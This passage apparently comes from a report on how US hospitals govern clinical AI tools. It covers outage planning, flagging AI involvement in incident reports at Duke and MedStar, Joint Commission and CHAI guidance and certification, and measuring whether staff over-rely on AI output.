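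In a hypothetical hospital pharmacy, the AI clears 300 prescriptions a day without review. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to check each one, an outage adds 25 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about three additional pharmacists. But if only 60 prescriptions are urgent, checking those takes five hours, and the rest can wait until the next day if the outage is short. The outage plan should therefore set out which prescriptions count as urgent, whom to call in if the outage lasts longer, and how the team will clear the backlog afterwards.

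Other systems may fail along with the AI. *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark*, a warning from the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, describes how outages spread, so that staff can lose medication records, test results and networked devices together. A plan for pharmacists to check prescriptions against the electronic record won't work if the record is down too. ECRI's main advice is to practise fallback procedures, and a practice run can also serve as one of the tests of unaided performance.

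### Getting AI into incident reports

Incident reporting depends on someone noticing that something went wrong, and the AI's part in the error is often invisible. Suppose AI software drafts a consultation note and leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. The doctor signs the note. A month later another doctor reads it and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a reaction. The hospital will probably record a prescribing error, because neither the patient nor the second doctor knows that AI drafted the note.

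Such omissions are common, according to Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at MedStar Health, a US hospital group. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), he reports that MedStar evaluated AI note-taking software and found several errors in the notes for each patient encounter, either missing information or material that did not belong.

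MedStar's reporting system lets staff indicate that AI may have contributed to an incident. Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because staff may blame a problem on something else. Nicoleta Economou, who runs AI governance at Duke Health, adds that a faulty AI can repeat the same error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it. Reports that each blame a different cause would not reveal this pattern.

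Duke has gone further in linking reports to particular tools. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom is Economou, describe the process:

1. The person reporting an incident ticks a flag if AI may have been involved.
2. A clinician who knows about AI and a monitor from the AI governance team join the hospital's usual review, alongside the people accountable for the tool.
3. The clinician records the severity, the root cause and the steps to prevent a repeat, including in cases where no harm occurred.
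4. The tool's owners carry out those steps, and serious events go to the leaders of AI governance.

Concerns that are not safety incidents, such as a confusing display, go to a separate central list. This is useful because a confusing display may later cause an injury.

The flag still works only if the reporter suspects the AI. A hospital could rely less on that suspicion by having its software attach to each incident report a list of the AI tools, with versions, used in the patient's case. In the penicillin example, the list would have to go back at least a month to include the note-taking software. It would not prove that the AI caused the reaction, but investigators would know to compare the note with a recording of the consultation, if one exists. Reported AI incidents would probably rise after this change, and managers should not take the rise as a sign that the tools had become less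 safe.

One hospital may see a rare fault only once. Joint Commission and CHAI therefore advise hospitals to treat AI-related events like other patient-safety events and, where appropriate, to share details without identifying the patient or the hospital. Hospitals can report to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects such reports in confidence, and to the FDA if the tool is a regulated device. Reporting under this guidance is voluntary, which makes it easier for hospitals to be open but leaves national data incomplete.

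### What hospitals and accreditors do in practice

By 2026 several US hospitals had adopted parts of this, but much of it was still only a plan or a recommendation.

| Organisation | In place | Planned or under way in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duke Health | One governance structure for more than 100 algorithms; an inbox for AI issues | Introducing the AI flag in incident reports |
| MedStar Health | A way to mark AI involvement in incident reports | Regular reassessment of each AI tool |
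| Bryan Health | Reviews before launch by specialist groups, each with 12 questions | Criteria for monitoring tools after launch |

These are the organisations' own accounts, and they describe procedures rather than results. Duke has also designed dashboards that show AI-related issues and safety events by severity, tool and location, adjusted for differences in volume. The published list of metrics doesn't include a catch rate or a wrongful override rate, so the dashboards would not show a difference between Ward A and Ward B unless someone reported the errors.

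A national survey found that 61% of US hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested it for bias (cited in Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026, *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). These figures concern evaluation in general, so the share that continually measures how well staff review the AI is probably much lower.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and CHAI published guidance that recommends regular testing, a dashboard and more frequent checks on tools that influence clinical decisions than on administrative ones. The Joint Commission had not made any of this a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers, when Palmieri and colleagues were writing. They point out that courts may still use the guidance to judge whether a hospital took reasonable care.

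CHAI followed with detailed playbooks on 27 May 2026. According to its *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026), these directly informed a new Joint Commission certification. The certification is voluntary and was launched in early June. It assesses how a hospital governs and monitors AI, and does not approve individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Joint Commission executives told Healthcare Dive that hospitals need a register of their AI products, a way to track changes to them and continuing monitoring, but can decide how to organise this.

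Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification, Digital Health Insights reported in August (*Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification*, 2026). The assessor picked a tool from the hospital's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor's contract, the data used to evaluate the tool and its risk assessment. The assessor then asked front-line staff whether and how they used it.

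Following one tool from contract to ward is a good way to find out whether a hospital applies its policy in practice. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that interviews are weaker evidence about over-reliance. An assessor could learn more by also asking for the catch rate and when the hospital last restored full review.

The flexible standards are partly meant for small hospitals, where one person may do several jobs. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many of them can afford independent audits and continuous monitoring. They also question why thousands of hospitals should each evaluate the same product, when hospitals don't re-examine every doctor the state has licensed.

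A central body could do much of the work of measuring the AI's own errors. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating hospitals and reports back to each one. But the catch rate and the wrongful override rate depend on a hospital's own staff and workload, so no central body can measure them without local data. Small hospitals that use the same tool could share a set of planted errors and test their own reviewers on it.
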